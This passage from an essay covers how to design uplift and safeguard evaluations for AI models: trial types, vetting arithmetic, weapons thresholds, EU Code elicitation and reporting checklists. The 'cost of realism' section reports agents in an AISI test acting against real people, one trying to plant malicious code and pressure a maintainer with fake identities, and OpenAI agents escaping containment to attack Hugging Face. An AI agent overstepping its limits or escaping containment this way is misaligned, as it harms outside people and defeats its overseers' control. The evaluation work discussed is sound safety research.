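Before a model's weights are published, evaluators should run the most demanding test of its maximum capability, including further training on the dangerous subject and larger computing budgets than attackers use today. They should also compare the model with open-weight models that people already have. If novices succeed in a trial, the danger is real and should count against publication. Their failure should not justify publication, because the weights will remain available after the result goes out of date.

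Before a company opens a hosted model to the public, evaluators should test the model without safeguards to find out how strong the safeguards have to be, then have skilled attackers test the finished product to find out whether those safeguards hold. Studies of ordinary users are also useful, mainly for measuring how often the product blocks harmless work. After release, the company can still change its decision based on what monitoring finds, because it controls the model.

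When a developer restricts a model to vetted users, it knows who the users are, so a pragmatic trial can copy real use. The trial could recruit approved scientists, rather than novices, and let them do their normal work with and without the model. The main dangers are a malicious insider and a stolen account, so the developer should also test what a skilled attacker could do with the more permissive version that vetted users receive.

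Vetting can greatly reduce risk even when the approved users gain the most, as some invented figures show. Suppose one person in 100,000 would attempt an attack. A public of 100 million would then include 1,000 attackers, and raising each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points would add one expected success. Among 10,000 approved scientists, the expected number of attackers is 0.1, so an uplift of 10 percentage points would add 0.01 expected successes. Limiting access to the scientists would therefore reduce the added risk a hundredfold, assuming that they are no more likely to attack than anyone else and that their accounts stay secure.

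An evaluation of a relaxed safeguard should compare it with the old one on both benefits and harms. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reports that its new filter cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. It also checked that the filter still generally stopped harmful requests and dual-use research requests. It has not published how many of those requests get past the new filter compared with the old one.

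Measuring the benefit and measuring the harm call for different kinds of trial. For the benefit, the company can run a pragmatic trial, randomly giving some ordinary users the new filter and counting how much more work they finish. Too few ordinary users are malicious to measure the harm this way, so skilled testers have to disguise dangerous requests as normal research and try to get them through. If all 300 independent attempts fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%. Attackers will later try other kinds, so the company should repeat the test after the new filter is in use.

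### Thresholds that specify an operator

The thresholds that companies set for themselves already determine much of the choice between trials. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the policy, labels the one for known weapons CB-1.

| Part of the definition | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons |
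|---|---|---|
| Operator | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering | A well-resourced team, for instance with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates |
| Task | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | Design a new one and carry the project through to its use |
| Amount of help | "Significantly help" | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
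| Comparison | None given in the definition | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

A trial is direct evidence about a threshold only if its participants resemble the operator in the threshold's definition. Active Site's novices, mostly undergraduates, had training close to that of the CB-1 operator, though their tasks covered only part of a weapons project. The biologists who wrote protocols for Anthropic had doctorates, so they do not resemble that operator. *CB Threat Models* records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, and part of the evidence it cites is that the model provides information that saves even experts a lot of time. That may be a sensible reason for caution, but someone with a basic background might not be able to use the same information.

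The definition of CB-1 also leaves out much of what a trial would need. "Significantly" could mean a doubling of the success rate or a tenfold increase, and the definition sets no time limit or control condition. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The fixed 2023 comparison for novel weapons is an improvement because it avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which each model is compared with recent ones and a large cumulative increase goes unnoticed.

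The EU Code also requires companies to use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant misuse actors could achieve and how the company expects people to use the model, including the software and tools around it. The requirement about misuse actors resembles an efficacy trial with a ceiling set by the attacker's resources. The requirement about expected use is closer to a pragmatic trial, so a company that follows the Code can't copy only one kind of trial.

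However, each company writes the scenarios that determine which misuse actors are relevant. Modest elicitation is enough if the company assumes a lone novice, but a scenario involving a state laboratory would require far more. The Code's description of chemical and biological risk covers both making weapons easier for more people to obtain and increasing the potential damage, so at least one scenario should involve someone skilled. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for inadequate elicitation and for improvements after the tests.

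### The cost of realism

A more realistic test can harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It wanted to know what a capable attacker could do, so it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

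AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the activity had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring caught it, because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents. Some faulty instructions also gave the agent the false impression that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope.

In a related incident the same month, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had escaped their containment, while AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In his view, their shared failure was a lack of monitoring. In the same article,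 the researcher Marius Hobbhahn considered AISI's experiment reasonable practice and supported its decision to disclose what happened.

This kind of realism makes a test partly a release, because it exposes the public to the model before anyone has decided that the model is safe. AISI now plans to restrict internet access to what each test needs, watch the agents in real time and check that the intended solution works. These changes will make the setting somewhat less like an attacker's, but a closed network can still reproduce many useful features of the internet.

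Testing on the open internet also didn't guarantee a realistic result. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real, or how much they believed they were in a fictional exercise. If an agent treats real people as part of a game, its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do in ordinary use.

### What a report should disclose

Medical journals have long asked authors to follow CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. *STREAM* takes it as a precedent for reports on AI. Its own checklist mainly covers benchmarks, so a report on an uplift trial needs items from both. Together they suggest that a developer should disclose:

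- **The threat and the operator:** what harm the test concerns, who would cause it and which decision the result will inform.
- **The model:** the exact version, which safeguards were on, and the prompts, tools and computing budget.
- **The participants:** how the organisers found them, what they already knew and what training they got.
- **What happened to everyone:** how many people joined each arm, used what they were given, dropped out and counted in the analysis.
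- **The comparison:** what the control arm could use and how much leakage the organisers found.
- **The results:** figures for each arm with their uncertainty, an example task and the method of grading.
- **The interpretation:** which results would have changed the conclusion, whether the developer chose them in advance, and any notable disagreement among the people who reviewed the evidence.

Evaluation reports should describe the model with particular care. Treweek and Zwarenstein cite a review of 80 medical studies, 41 of which did not fully describe the treatment. Without a full description, it is hard for a doctor to use the treatment or judge whether it would suit her patients. A report that identifies its model only as "Claude" or "GPT-5" is incomplete in the same way. Researchers who follow an extension of CONSORT for pragmatic trials should also describe any resources they added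 to the usual setting, which in an uplift trial would include a supplied laboratory, technical support and a model without its filters.

Some of this information could help an attacker. *STREAM* recommends leaving sensitive details out of the report but showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. It also recommends that developers report how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. Giving the dates of the final results and the release decision would show this without revealing anything dangerous.
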